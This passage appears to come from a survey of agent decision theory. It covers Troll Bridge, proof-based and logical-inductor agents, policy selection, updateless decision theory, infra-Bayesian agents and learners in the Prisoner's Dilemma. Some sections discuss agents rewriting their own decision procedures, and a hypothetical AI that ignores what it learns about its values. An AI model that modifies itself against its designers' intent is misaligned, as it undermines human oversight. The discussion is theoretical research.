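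Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, had no troll. It was meant to counter the idea that short proofs show what would really follow from an action, while spurious proofs are long because they rely on a proof that the agent won't take the action. The proof of D is short, and it doesn't start from a proof that the agent stays.

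### Why a probabilistic agent also stays

A probabilistic agent ought to do better, since it can weigh a small risk against a large gain. If it gave the explosion a probability of 1 percent, crossing would be worth 9.80 on average.

The agent in the probabilistic version of *Troll Bridge* gives probability 1 to whatever its system proves and probability 0 to whatever its system refutes. Under its chicken rule, it crosses if crossing has probability 0 and stays if staying has probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, and stays if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

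Suppose the system proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. Its conditional expectation is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if the system proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem the system proves that it does. The agent becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and it stays.

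The size of the loss makes no difference. If an explosion took away only a millionth of a point, crossing would be worthwhile even with a 99.9 percent chance of an explosion, but the agent would still refuse. The argument also doesn't require logical omniscience. The agent only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

The chicken rule was meant to block spurious proofs, but here a new spurious proof depends on it. Random exploration, which is similar to the chicken rule, doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a similar argument applies if the troll also punishes exploration. Demski claims, without giving a proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

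An agent that learns only from rewards can learn to cross the bridge. If it starts out optimistic about crossing, it crosses, gets a reward of 10 and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic and the troll punishes exploration, its starting beliefs may keep it from ever learning to cross. An agent that reasons logically refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs are.

### Accepting the result

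A commenter under *Troll Bridge* thought the basic argument sounded sane when rephrased as follows. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its proof system is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Another commenter pointed out that the agent's belief that crossing would blow up the bridge is correct from the outside, since an agent with this code crosses only if PA is inconsistent.

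Demski replied with a chess example. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she concludes that she would bungle them too. She has treated the move as evidence that she is a poor player before working out whether it is good.

The commenter answered that a player whose skill varies from day to day may be right to treat a strange move as a bad sign. Demski conceded this, and now said that the inference goes wrong only if the player has no other reason to think the move foolish. He could even see the proof-based agent as sane, because it never takes risks and can't know that crossing is safe.

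He did not extend this to the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing foolish, since its certainty comes entirely from the circular argument. This seems right. Someone who accepts the result for both agents has to say that a rational agent should give up 10 points to avoid losing a millionth of a point, whatever the odds.

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory accept that the agent's action controls whether PA is consistent, and regard the problem as unfair. Demski agreed that this is the crux. Another commenter argued that someone who watches the agent step onto the bridge may infer that its reasoning is inconsistent, but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to step onto it.

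### Changing how the agent responds to proofs

The argument depends on the agent believing a proof once one exists. The 2018 post *Passing Troll Bridge* tries to prevent this in a logical inductor. In its version, crossing successfully has a payoff of 1 and staying has a payoff of 0.5. The troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of 0, only when the agent crosses as an exploration step.

The post first considers an inductor that assigns a sentence probability 1 as soon as it is proved, and concludes that this inductor probably fails. The standard inductor also seems able to fail, because its budgets limit only what a trader might lose. Buying a proved sentence carries no risk, so even a trader with little money may buy an enormous number of shares. If crossing is proved to be bad, these purchases can outweigh the trades of everyone betting otherwise, in which case the agent does not cross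 and Löb's theorem applies.

This loophole also affects Garrabrant's example of the rich trader who keeps an agent on the 5 dollars. When a proof appears that taking the 10 yields 10 dollars, a poor trader can bet on it heavily enough to defeat the rich one. *Passing Troll Bridge* concludes that this invalidates Garrabrant's argument that different logical inductors may settle on different bills. The agent may still settle on the 5, however, because the post also reports a strong suspicion that a suitable order of proofs could make any given inductor settle on either bill.

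The proposed repair uses a trader's remaining wealth to limit how many shares it may buy, even of a proved sentence. It then adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that buys contracts on a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. If the price falls to 50.5 cents, the enforcer spends everything it has. While its money lasts, the expected payoff of crossing stays above 0.505, and the estimate for staying eventually remains below that. The agent crosses, nearly all crossings succeed, and traders who bet against them lose money on average.

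The other traders could still get lucky and become richer than the enforcer. The post argues that this is very unlikely if the enforcer starts rich enough, but the argument needs a version of the gambler's ruin theorem that the post doesn't prove. It also assumes that proofs about past crossings don't arrive in an order biased towards explosions.

The modified market is technically no longer a logical inductor, because a trader whose bets grow rapidly can exploit it. The author claims that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for the market, but calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects that a true solution will not use exploration.

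Demski objects that the method seems unprincipled. Giving full weight to proofs is normally an improvement, because traders can profit from a market that undervalues a proved sentence. Here, doing so would make the agent choose worse, and nothing in the theory of belief explains why the agent should give proofs less weight in this case.

Another suggestion was for the agent to stop thinking when more thought would do harm. Demski answered that the harmful proof is short and an inductor's early beliefs are unreliable. The agent would have to stop before it found the proof but after its beliefs had become good enough to act on.

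### Demski's account of counterfactuals

By April 2021, Demski thought the problem was "mostly settled", provided that some mathematics worked out. In his post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he tries to reconcile two claims that seem to conflict.

The first comes from a Dutch book argument. Demski holds that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its expectation conditional on taking that action. This favours conditional probabilities, the second of the three answers. Eisenstat came to accept the argument, though he had preferred a more permissive theory in which counterfactuals are subjective and almost the only rule is that they must be right about the action the agent really takes.

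The second claim is that an agent which calculates its counterfactuals from conditional probabilities fails Troll Bridge. Demski's way out is to keep the two expectations equal in practice without defining one by the other. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10, and it has not derived this number from its conditional probabilities. The Löbian argument then runs as follows:

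1. Suppose the system proves that crossing yields −10.
2. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation may stay at 10.
3. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it crosses because crossing looks good. The chicken rule plays no part, and the bridge holds.
4. A proof that crossing yields −10 therefore wouldn't make this true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

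Without the harmful proof, nothing forces the conditional expectation down to −10. It can also be 10, so the two expectations agree and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The expectations differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false.

A troll could punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski replies that such a troll blows up the bridge for any agent that doesn't reason purely by conditional probabilities, and any agent that does reason that way doesn't cross. No agent could then cross successfully, so refusing would no longer be a mistake.

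Demski's confidence rested partly on a comparison with probability theory, whose axioms determine which sets of beliefs fit together but not which beliefs are correct. He thought researchers had wasted effort looking for the one correct set of counterfactuals, when they needed only a few rules of coherence and a proof that an agent would learn the rest from experience.

### What he left to be proved

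Demski had not constructed an agent of this kind. The main difficulty is to make the two expectations agree without letting proofs control both.

His example is a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, 1 dollar in the small box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the big one. A trader based on physical causation assumes that taking both boxes always pays 1 dollar more than taking only the big one. If the agent is equally likely to do either, this trader values one box at 5 dollars and two boxes at 6. A rival trader values them at 10 dollars and 1 dollar, which is what the agent would actually receive in each case.

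Suppose the agent takes one box and gets 10 dollars. The rival was right about this action, but the permissive theory also keeps its bet on the other action open. If the first trader dominates the market, the price implies that two boxes would have paid 11 dollars, and no experience can correct that price. The rival may lose as much on the untaken action as it gained on the one taken. Demski asked readers to check this sketch, but if it is right, the agent may never learn to take one box.

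A conditional contract avoids this because it is void when its condition is false. But it consists of ordinary shares, so a proof that crossing yields −10 immediately changes its price, and the agent faces the Troll Bridge problem again. Demski suggested a contract that traders can't take apart. It settles only when the agent actually crosses, so a trader who relies on the proof earns nothing unless a crossing ends badly. He admitted in the comments under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that this "sounds like a huge hack".

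A commenter there raised a deeper objection. Suppose the agent derives its counterfactuals from a separate system X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X reasons enough like PA, the argument can be repeated inside X. Demski agreed that this was serious and answered that X should be very weak, but he accepted that the wrong starting distribution of wealth among the traders could bring the problem back. He said he had made it permissible for a rational agent to cross, but had no proposal that would make the Löbian reasoning irrational.

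He also wanted a theorem about learning. If the two expectations kept disagreeing about an action, a patient agent would have a reason to try it to gain information. This would replace random exploration, and the agent could avoid actions that looked too dangerous. The theorem would need to assume that no actions are traps, or at least that the agent doesn't believe any of them is.

The list also included "tiling", which means that an agent would choose to keep its own way of deciding if it could rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. Löb's theorem was an obstacle in earlier work on tiling because the agents had to prove that their actions met some standard. Probabilistic reasoning avoids that requirement, but probabilities alone don't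 help in Troll Bridge, where the agent's probabilities follow its proofs. The tiling results therefore don't supply the missing account of counterfactuals. Readers of the 2021 post later asked whether anyone had worked out the mathematics, and no one answered in the thread.

### Are all counterpossibles true?

Philosophers have a similar dispute. On David Lewis's influential account, "if A were true, C would be true" is true if C is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the statement counts as true whatever C is. Philosophers who accept this consequence are called vacuists.

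If an agent stays, a vacuist has to accept both "if it crossed, it would get 10" and "if it crossed, it would get −10", so true counterfactuals can't rank the agent's actions. The agent must rank them using something else, such as its conditional probabilities while it is still unsure what it will do. A vacuist also can't call the agent's belief about the explosion false, only unhelpful.

Opponents of vacuism think some counterpossibles are plainly false. Daniel Nolan's well-known example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in South America at the time would not have cared, and it seems wrong to say that they would have. To explain the difference between these two claims, these philosophers allow impossible worlds, in which a contradiction is true or some law of logic fails.

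This is the third answer in its purest form, and it lets us say that the agent is wrong about the bridge. But the agent needs to know which impossible worlds are most similar to the real one. If every logical consequence of a truth in such a world is also true there, the Löbian argument can start again. Otherwise, someone has to specify which inferences still hold. The same choice arises with Demski's very weak system X.

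Timothy Williamson, who defends vacuism, argues that counterpossibles seem false only until one works out their consequences. If 5 plus 7 were 13, then 5 plus 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. Someone who got no answers right in a quiz would then have got one right. This should worry an agent, because the more consequences it works out, the less sensible its counterfactuals may become. Demski's agent that crosses for a long time and then finds a proof would be an example.

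One could avoid the impossibility by imagining a different program in the agent's place, since that program can cross. In Newcomb's problem, however, one must then decide whether the predictor's copy of the agent changes too. If it doesn't, the agent should take both boxes, and if it does, one needs a theory of which other calculations change with the agent's.

The second and third answers are also hard to combine. Suppose "if A, then B" is a sentence whose probability always equals the probability of B given A, even after one learns whether B is true. Learning that B is true gives the sentence probability 1, and learning that B is false gives it probability 0. Averaging over the two cases, the sentence has the same probability as B. So A could never be evidence for or against B, and an agent's action could never be evidence about its payoff. In the comments, Demski accepted that this argument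 looks damaging for the general thesis and that his own hope for something similar might be "deranged". A workable version would have to restrict the equality, or treat counterfactual expectations as prices that don't belong to any sentence.

### What would settle the question

An explicit algorithm, with a theorem guaranteeing its behaviour, would decisively support Demski's approach. The algorithm would give probability 1 to whatever it has proved, and in a repeated Troll Bridge, the share of rounds in which it doesn't cross would tend to zero. Its counterfactual expectations would approach its conditional expectations wherever it gets enough feedback, without forced exploration. The theorem would also have to cover trolls that target the algorithm's own method of forming counterfactuals, at least when some other agent could cross safely.

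An impossibility theorem would support the other side if it showed that every agent that fully trusts its proofs and can't be exploited by a bookmaker must fail some version of Troll Bridge that another agent can pass. We would then have to accept the refusal to cross or give up one of those two requirements.

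## Should an agent choose before it works out the facts?

Suppose a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails loses 100 dollars by paying and gains nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars on average. An updateless agent chooses its policy using the odds from before the toss, so it pays.

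Suppose Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin. Before anyone calculates the digit, the odds are still even and the same argument supports paying. But once the agent has calculated it, paying means giving up 100 dollars for the sake of a case that is mathematically impossible. The agent also controls when it learns the digit, because it decides how long to calculate. So it has to decide how much to work out before it settles on a policy.

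### A bit the predictor doesn't know

The second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* repeats this problem daily. The agent knows whether a bit *b* is 0 or 1. A predictor with far more computing power doesn't know *b* and gives the two values even odds, but it can tell exactly what the agent would do under either value. The agent takes 5 or 10 dollars. It also gets a large reward if *b* is 1 and it would have taken the 5 dollars had *b* been 0.

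If we set the large reward at 100 dollars, a figure chosen only for illustration, the four possible policies are worth the following amounts:

| Policy | Payoff if *b* = 0 | Payoff if *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the 5 only if *b* = 0 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take the 5 only if *b* = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy gives up 5 dollars on half the days and earns 100 dollars more on the other half, but an agent that learns from its rewards doesn't find it. When *b* is 0, the large reward isn't available, so taking the 10 always brings 5 dollars more. When *b* is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done in the other case, and its actual choice can't change that, so the 10 is again better by 5 dollars. The agent's experiments confirm both comparisons, at least if those under one value of *b*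 are independent of those under the other, so it settles on always taking the 10. A BRIA also misses the best policy, because when *b* is 0, a hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 10 dollars always earns that amount.

A weak predictor can't foresee the agent's random experiments, and that alone can cause the agent to learn the wrong lesson. Garrabrant avoided this problem by making the predictor very powerful, but the agent still fails.

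Garrabrant thinks such cases arise all the time, even though the set-up looks contrived. Someone who sometimes has a secret may do well to be evasive even when there is nothing to hide, because otherwise the evasiveness would give the secret away. Being evasive is a social disadvantage on the days without a secret. Poker players face the same problem whenever their bets could reveal their cards.

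The failure also makes the agent unstable. Before it learns *b*, it can predict that it will take the 10 either way and earn 10 dollars on average. With the illustrative reward, it would pay up to 47.50 dollars for a device that forced it to take the 5 if *b* turned out to be 0. An agent that could rewrite its own code would have a reason to change how it decides.

### No earlier beliefs to return to

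A Bayesian agent can solve the problem if it ignores its observation of *b* and uses its prior, the probabilities it started with. All its later beliefs come from conditioning this prior, which assigns a probability to every combination of *b* and the agent's other possible observations. The agent can therefore use the prior to compare whole policies, as in the table.

A logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences described earlier, has no such starting point. Between day 10 and day 100, more traders enter the market and wealth moves among them, and the day-10 prices need not reflect these later changes. The day-100 prices therefore aren't just the day-10 prices conditioned on the theorems proved in between. The early prices may also be wildly wrong, since the theory gives no guarantee for any particular day.

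Researchers have tried to build something closer to a prior. *Universal Inductors* defines a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings. The sequence as a whole must meet the logical induction criterion without being given any theorems. Each member is a proper probability distribution, so one could condition it on later discoveries. But Garrabrant reports that universal inductors do not work for this purpose.

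Even with a usable early set of beliefs, the agent may already know *b* if it thinks a lot before choosing its policy, and may not understand the problem if it thinks very little.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise. On day *n*, the agent does the following:

1. It runs a logical inductor only up to an earlier stage f(*n*).
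2. It uses those early prices to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list. A policy is a program that takes the market's prices at stage *n* and returns an action.
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate, except when it tries one at random as an experiment.
4. It runs the inductor up to stage *n* and does what the policy prescribes.

The agent can still use what it learns later, because its policy can depend on that knowledge. In the hidden-bit problem, suppose stage f(*n*) comes after the agent's beliefs have become sensible but before it learns *b*. The prices at that stage put *b* at even odds, so the policy of taking the 5 only when *b* is 0 has the highest estimate, and the agent follows it once it learns *b*. The agent pays Omega in the version with the digit of pi for the same reason, provided stage f(*n*) is too early to calculate the digit.

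The list of policies has to grow slowly. If it held many poorly understood policies, the market's highest estimate would often be too high. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit from these errors by betting against whichever policies have the highest estimates.

Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out what the predictor has done before it chooses, and then taking both boxes always looks better by 1,000 dollars. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the large box empty. If the agent selects a policy first, the predictor may be too weak to follow the agent's later calculations but still strong enough to follow the choice of policy. The agent then has a reason to select a policy of taking one box at the early stage. If the predictor fills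 the box whenever it is at least 95 percent confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can gain a little by taking both boxes in slightly fewer than 5 percent of cases.

In XOR blackmail, an agent that chooses early does better by refusing to pay. In the version in *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost the owner 10,000 dollars. A perfect predictor sends the owner a letter if either the house has termites or the owner will respond by sending 100 dollars, but not both. An owner who reads the letter and reasons by conditional probability will pay, because paying is a sure sign that there are no termites. But paying doesn't make termites less likely. Owners who would refuse lose 100 dollars on average, while owners who would pay lose 199, because they also get the letter and pay whenever the house has no termites. Demski expects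 policy selection to settle on refusing.

### How early is early enough

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", because everything depends on the function f and the theory gives no rule for choosing it. A slower-growing f keeps the agent ignorant of more facts when it selects a policy, so the agent handles more problems that involve easily computed bits. But the agent then relies on a cruder market to choose, and takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies.

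One reader asked why the agent couldn't use an even earlier stage, f(f(*n*)), to decide how stage f(*n*) should choose. Another commenter answered that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much but give more control to a very early stage that makes silly decisions. This commenter thought no general solution was possible, because a market that is too early lacks information the agent should have used, and nobody can say which information that is without having already thought about it. Someone else suggested that the agent look for muggings at the very beginning and commit itself as soon as it finds one. Demski replied that a logical inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging.

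He also expected policy selection to fail Troll Bridge. A slow f delays the discovery of the harmful proof, but as long as f keeps growing, the early stage eventually finds it and the agent stops crossing. He hadn't checked this argument in detail, and a commenter doubted that it works.

By 2019 Demski was more critical of the whole approach. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argues that updateless decision theory (UDT) has failed to extend to logical uncertainty because thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. For the theory to work, early beliefs would have to reflect all the ways later calculations might turn out, or at least how unreliable those early beliefs are, and nobody had found beliefs that did either.

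Demski's other criticism concerns several updateless agents in one world. Such an agent gains by committing to a policy before others decide, because they then have to respond to it. If two of them meet, each tries to commit before the other, which he calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each therefore chooses after less thought, even though a whole policy is harder to choose than a single action.

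Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, replied that multiplayer games have no best player, because which player does best depends on who else is playing. He saw this as a limit on any theory but still thought that UDT solves a good part of the problem. Demski agreed that no strategy works against every opponent, but he wanted at least some way to reason about other agents, comparable to the way ordinary decision theory identifies the best choice given an agent's uncertainty.

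Another exchange under the same post shows how an agent can lose by not being updateless about logic. One commenter defended an agent that searches without limit for provable lower bounds on its payoff, and said that others couldn't exploit it for thinking more. A second commenter imagined playing chicken against it. A human driver with far less computing power can predict that the agent will simulate him, prove that he drives straight, and then swerve. So he drives straight. The first commenter conceded that the agent would swerve. The agent loses because it treats the proof about the driver as a fixed fact, although he chose his move because he expected that proof.

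Demski called his position awkward. He still thought it wise to be updateless about coin flips and other empirical facts, and he no longer saw how that could make sense for mathematical facts, but he was reluctant to treat the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

### Making the choice of policy affordable

Diffractor's *UDT1.01*, a planned series of ten posts, starts from how much computation it takes to choose a policy. Suppose an agent sees one of two possible observations in each of ten rounds and responds with one of two actions. It can face 1,023 situations, counting every sequence of fewer than ten observations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with more than 300 digits. No search method can avoid comparing them all in general, because an environment could reward one arbitrary policy and punish all the others.

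Diffractor concludes that one has to assume more about the environment, and returns to an older version of UDT. The standard version, UDT 1.1, chooses the best complete policy at the start. UDT 1.0 chooses only its present action, but judges that action by its effect on the payoff expected at the start, including effects that occur through predictions. UDT 1.0 needs much less computation, and in the hidden-bit problem it would still take the 5 when *b* is 0.

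This saving makes it harder for the agent to coordinate its choices across situations. Suppose an agent may find itself in either of two situations and gets 10 dollars if it would choose A in both, 4 dollars if it would choose B in both, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose B in the other situation, B is also its best choice here, so it never reaches the better policy of choosing A in both. Diffractor accepts such local optima and looks for environments where they do little harm, such as those where the effect of one choice hardly depends on the others.

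The distinction between observations an agent can plan for and those it can't is important for logical facts. An agent can list the possible readings of a sensor and fix a response to each. It has no prepared response to the results of long calculations, including those it needs to work out what its own prior implies. Diffractor therefore discusses when an agent should defer to its past self and when to its present one in the fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*.

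This is the same problem as choosing f, in a setting where one might prove something about it. The series is supposed to present an algorithm in its eighth post, but its index lists only the first five. Until the algorithm appears, *UDT1.01* analyzes the difficulty and provides some tools for reducing its effects.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Diffractor and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, changes the agent's initial beliefs. A Bayesian agent must give every hypothesis a probability, but an infra-Bayesian agent may also consider a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected payoff over that set is highest.

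*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent knows only that one arm of a slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. It always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 payouts per pull.

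Caution can increase regret when the danger is rare. In another test, the arm that gives a reward more often may also carry a small risk of losing 1,000 points. When 99 percent of worlds contained this trap, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that started out 99 percent sure there was no trap. When only 1 percent of worlds contained it, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

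The infra-Bayesian agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In the version Aryal and colleagues simulated, the small box holds 1 dollar and the large one holds 10 dollars or nothing. The agent chooses its probability *p* of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α responds to that choice. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 adds 10(2α − 1) dollars to the expected contents of the large box but gives up the 1 dollar in the small box. One-boxing is therefore better whenever α is above 0.55, and the simulated agent switched to it at that point. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also does as well as possible in two related problems, a coordination game and Death in Damascus, in which a traveller chooses between two cities and Death waits in the city it predicted the traveller would choose.

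These results come from simulations and don't prove a general theorem about predictors. The agent knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. None of the problems contains a mathematical fact that the agent could calculate.

In the hidden-bit problem, an agent that treats *b* as Knightian and plans for the worst case makes the same choice as the learning agent. It always takes the 10, because that guarantees 10 dollars, while taking the 5 when *b* is 0 guarantees only 5. To get the higher average, it would have to give *b* even odds.

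With those odds, the infra-Bayesian rule for learning helps. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the rule keeps their expected payoff as a fixed sum and adds it to the value of what remains. Suppose the agent learns that *b* is 0. Taking the 5 contributes 2.50 dollars from the present case and 55 dollars from the case now ruled out, whereas taking the 10 contributes 5 dollars from each. If the agent compares these totals for whole policies before rescaling them, it takes the 5 and has no reason to regret its original plan. So the theory lets the agent keep acting on the earlier odds. For a digit of pi, however, someone still has to supply the odds and decide when a calculation counts as an observation.

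### The case for using what one has learned

Demski later argued that an agent should eventually stop relying on its early beliefs to make choices. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which Omega returns every week, always with the same digit of pi, and asks for another 100 dollars. Under UDT, if the first payment was right, so is every later one. By the hundredth week the agent has paid 10,000 dollars for the benefit of a world in which the digit is different.

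Several readers were happy to keep paying, and Demski admitted in the comments that the example mainly persuades people who already agree with him. He put more weight on another example, in which an agent's prior gives a probability of one half to Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone with a policy of refusing Omega. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent also refuses on Earth, however much evidence it has that it lives there. An agent needs a broad prior in order to learn, and a broad prior will give some weight to many such worlds.

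A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem, since they may believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski thought the problem was worse for UDT, because an agent that updates can deal with strange hypotheses in ways that don't help an updateless agent. Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards a policy there may be one that punishes it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case but doubted that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out.

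Demski's proposed standard, Eventual Learning, lets the agent choose its policy using only beliefs it held before some cutoff, but the cutoff must keep moving forward so that the agent eventually takes every fact into account. This doesn't force the agent to take the 10 in the hidden-bit problem, because *b* is a new bit every day and an agent whose cutoff moves slowly enough can always choose by beliefs that predate it. Demski wants the agent to learn to pay Omega when each request depends on a new coin, and to stop paying when Omega keeps using the same one. Policy selection meets this standard as long as f keeps growing.

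He also sketches a justification in which the agent's possible selves bargain with one another. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has 500 dollars. Each payment costs the unlucky self 100 dollars and brings the lucky self 10,000. A standard bargaining solution, due to John Nash, maximises the product of the two selves' final wealth. Two payments leave them with 300 and 20,500 dollars, a product of 6.15 million. Three payments give a product of 6.1 million, and five give zero. The agent should therefore pay twice and then refuse. Demski calls the argument hand-wavy because the unlucky self gets nothing in return for what it gives up.

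### Would the agent rewrite itself?

The main argument against an agent using what it has learned comes from self-modification. Before the agent learns a fact, it can foresee that acting on that fact will lose it money, so it prefers to make itself updateless, as in the hidden-bit problem. Anyone who builds an agent that updates should therefore expect it to stop updating.

Demski replied that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. An agent with a broad prior might rewrite itself because the prior is foolish, and if people can see that UDT has trouble learning, a rational agent can see it too. A commenter added that an agent's decision tomorrow may correlate with different facts than its decision today does, so today's agent may not want to leave the choice to tomorrow's, even if both are updateless. Demski answered that any theorem of this kind needs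 assumptions, and that one could assume there are no such differences. The commenter thought this was a big assumption, especially if the later agent is far more intelligent than the earlier one.

The argument also assumes that the agent trusts its prior. Demski imagines people who have to give a powerful AI a prior and can't decide which of two candidates is right, although the AI could find out. They would surely want the AI to find out and act on the answer, and he thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

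Slepnev objected that ordinary UDT already handles this, because a policy can prescribe finding out first. Demski replied with the example of an AI that is unsure whether it should value rainbows or puppies. Suppose filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are, and everything else is worth nothing. Finding out and acting accordingly is worth 95 on average, and always making rainbows is worth only 50, so Slepnev is right about this case. But suppose each set of values also applies to what the AI would do in the world where the other set is correct. Always making rainbows then scores 200 if rainbows matter and 0 if puppies do, for an average of 100, while finding out still scores 95, so the updateless AI makes rainbows whatever it learns.

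Slepnev doubted that such values make sense. Demski replied that they are mathematically possible, since a utility function can refer to the results of arbitrary computations. He added that a broad prior would include them along with much other nonsense. Demski's case against complete updatelessness is therefore strongest where the prior is least trustworthy. In the hidden-bit problem, the even odds come from a long run of similar bits, so his argument gives the agent no reason to abandon those odds.

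A commenter under Demski's post, probably Kosoy, thinks an agent should keep using its prior about physical events but learn about mathematical facts from experience, as the agents in learning theory do. The commenter believes a formal version of this standard implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

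## Can agents of equal power cooperate without proofs?

The predictor is much stronger than the agent in the hidden-bit problem and weaker in Agent Simulates Predictor, but two agents dealing with each other may be about equally strong. Programs that search for proofs can cooperate in this case. Two copies of DupocBot do so once their search limit is large enough, but each needs a short proof about the other's code. An agent that relies on probabilities or experience could cooperate without a proof if it learned that its own choice and the other agent's are correlated, but one of Garrabrant's examples shows how it can learn the opposite.

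### A predictor with the agent's own beliefs

The agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses a logical inductor and occasionally takes each bill at random. In this version of the five-and-ten problem, a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent forecasts its choice, and the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5 bill. Suppose, for illustration, that the payoff in dollars is the value of the bill taken plus 100 times the forecast probability of taking the $5 bill.

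If the agent consistently takes the 5, the forecast is close to 100 percent and the agent earns about 105 dollars a day. One day a random number makes it take the 10. The predictor can't foresee the random number, so its forecast doesn't change, and the agent earns 110 dollars. The agent's estimate for the 10 is now higher than for the 5, so it begins to take the 10 on purpose. This lowers the forecast and the reward, but the 10 still pays 5 dollars more than the 5 at any given forecast. If the forecast is 60 percent, for example, the 5 pays 65 dollars and the 10 pays 70. The agent ends up taking the 10 nearly every day and earning little more than 10 dollars each time.

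The agent's data are accurate, because an exploratory 10 doesn't lower that day's forecast. If the predictor were strong enough to foresee the experiments, a random 10 would earn only 10 dollars and a random 5 would earn 105, so the agent would learn the right lesson.

Garrabrant applies the same reasoning to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player −1. If both start by cooperating, a random defection earns the agent 2 because the imitator fails to predict it. The agent learns to defect, and the imitator learns to expect this and defects too. From then on, cooperating at random earns the agent −1, so its random experiments confirm that defecting is better. The agent sees that the imitator defects more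 and more, but treats this as independent of its own action.

### Learners that play each other

A BRIA, the learner that follows hypotheses as long as they deliver the rewards they promise, doesn't need random experiments, but this alone doesn't solve the problem posed by Garrabrant's predictor. Suppose the hypotheses have access to the day's forecast before the choice, as Garrabrant's agent does. One hypothesis can recommend taking the $10 and promise $10 plus $100 times the forecast chance. It always delivers that reward, so the BRIA must earn that much on average, and it can do so only by taking the $10 in nearly every round.

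A BRIA does better against an exact copy of itself that receives the same inputs. The two always act alike, so each earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A hypothesis that recommends cooperation and promises 1 is never wrong, and one that promises 2 for defection fails every test.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that two BRIAs that aren't copies can learn to cooperate in nearly every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. This follows from a more general result about each player's maximin, which is the most it can guarantee itself by a fixed action, whatever the other player does. For any two sets of hypotheses and any joint pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin, there are two BRIAs whose play converges to a pattern as close to that one as we like. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's maximin is 0, which it gets by defecting. Learners that minimise regret always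 end up defecting, and so does fictitious play, in which each player responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves.

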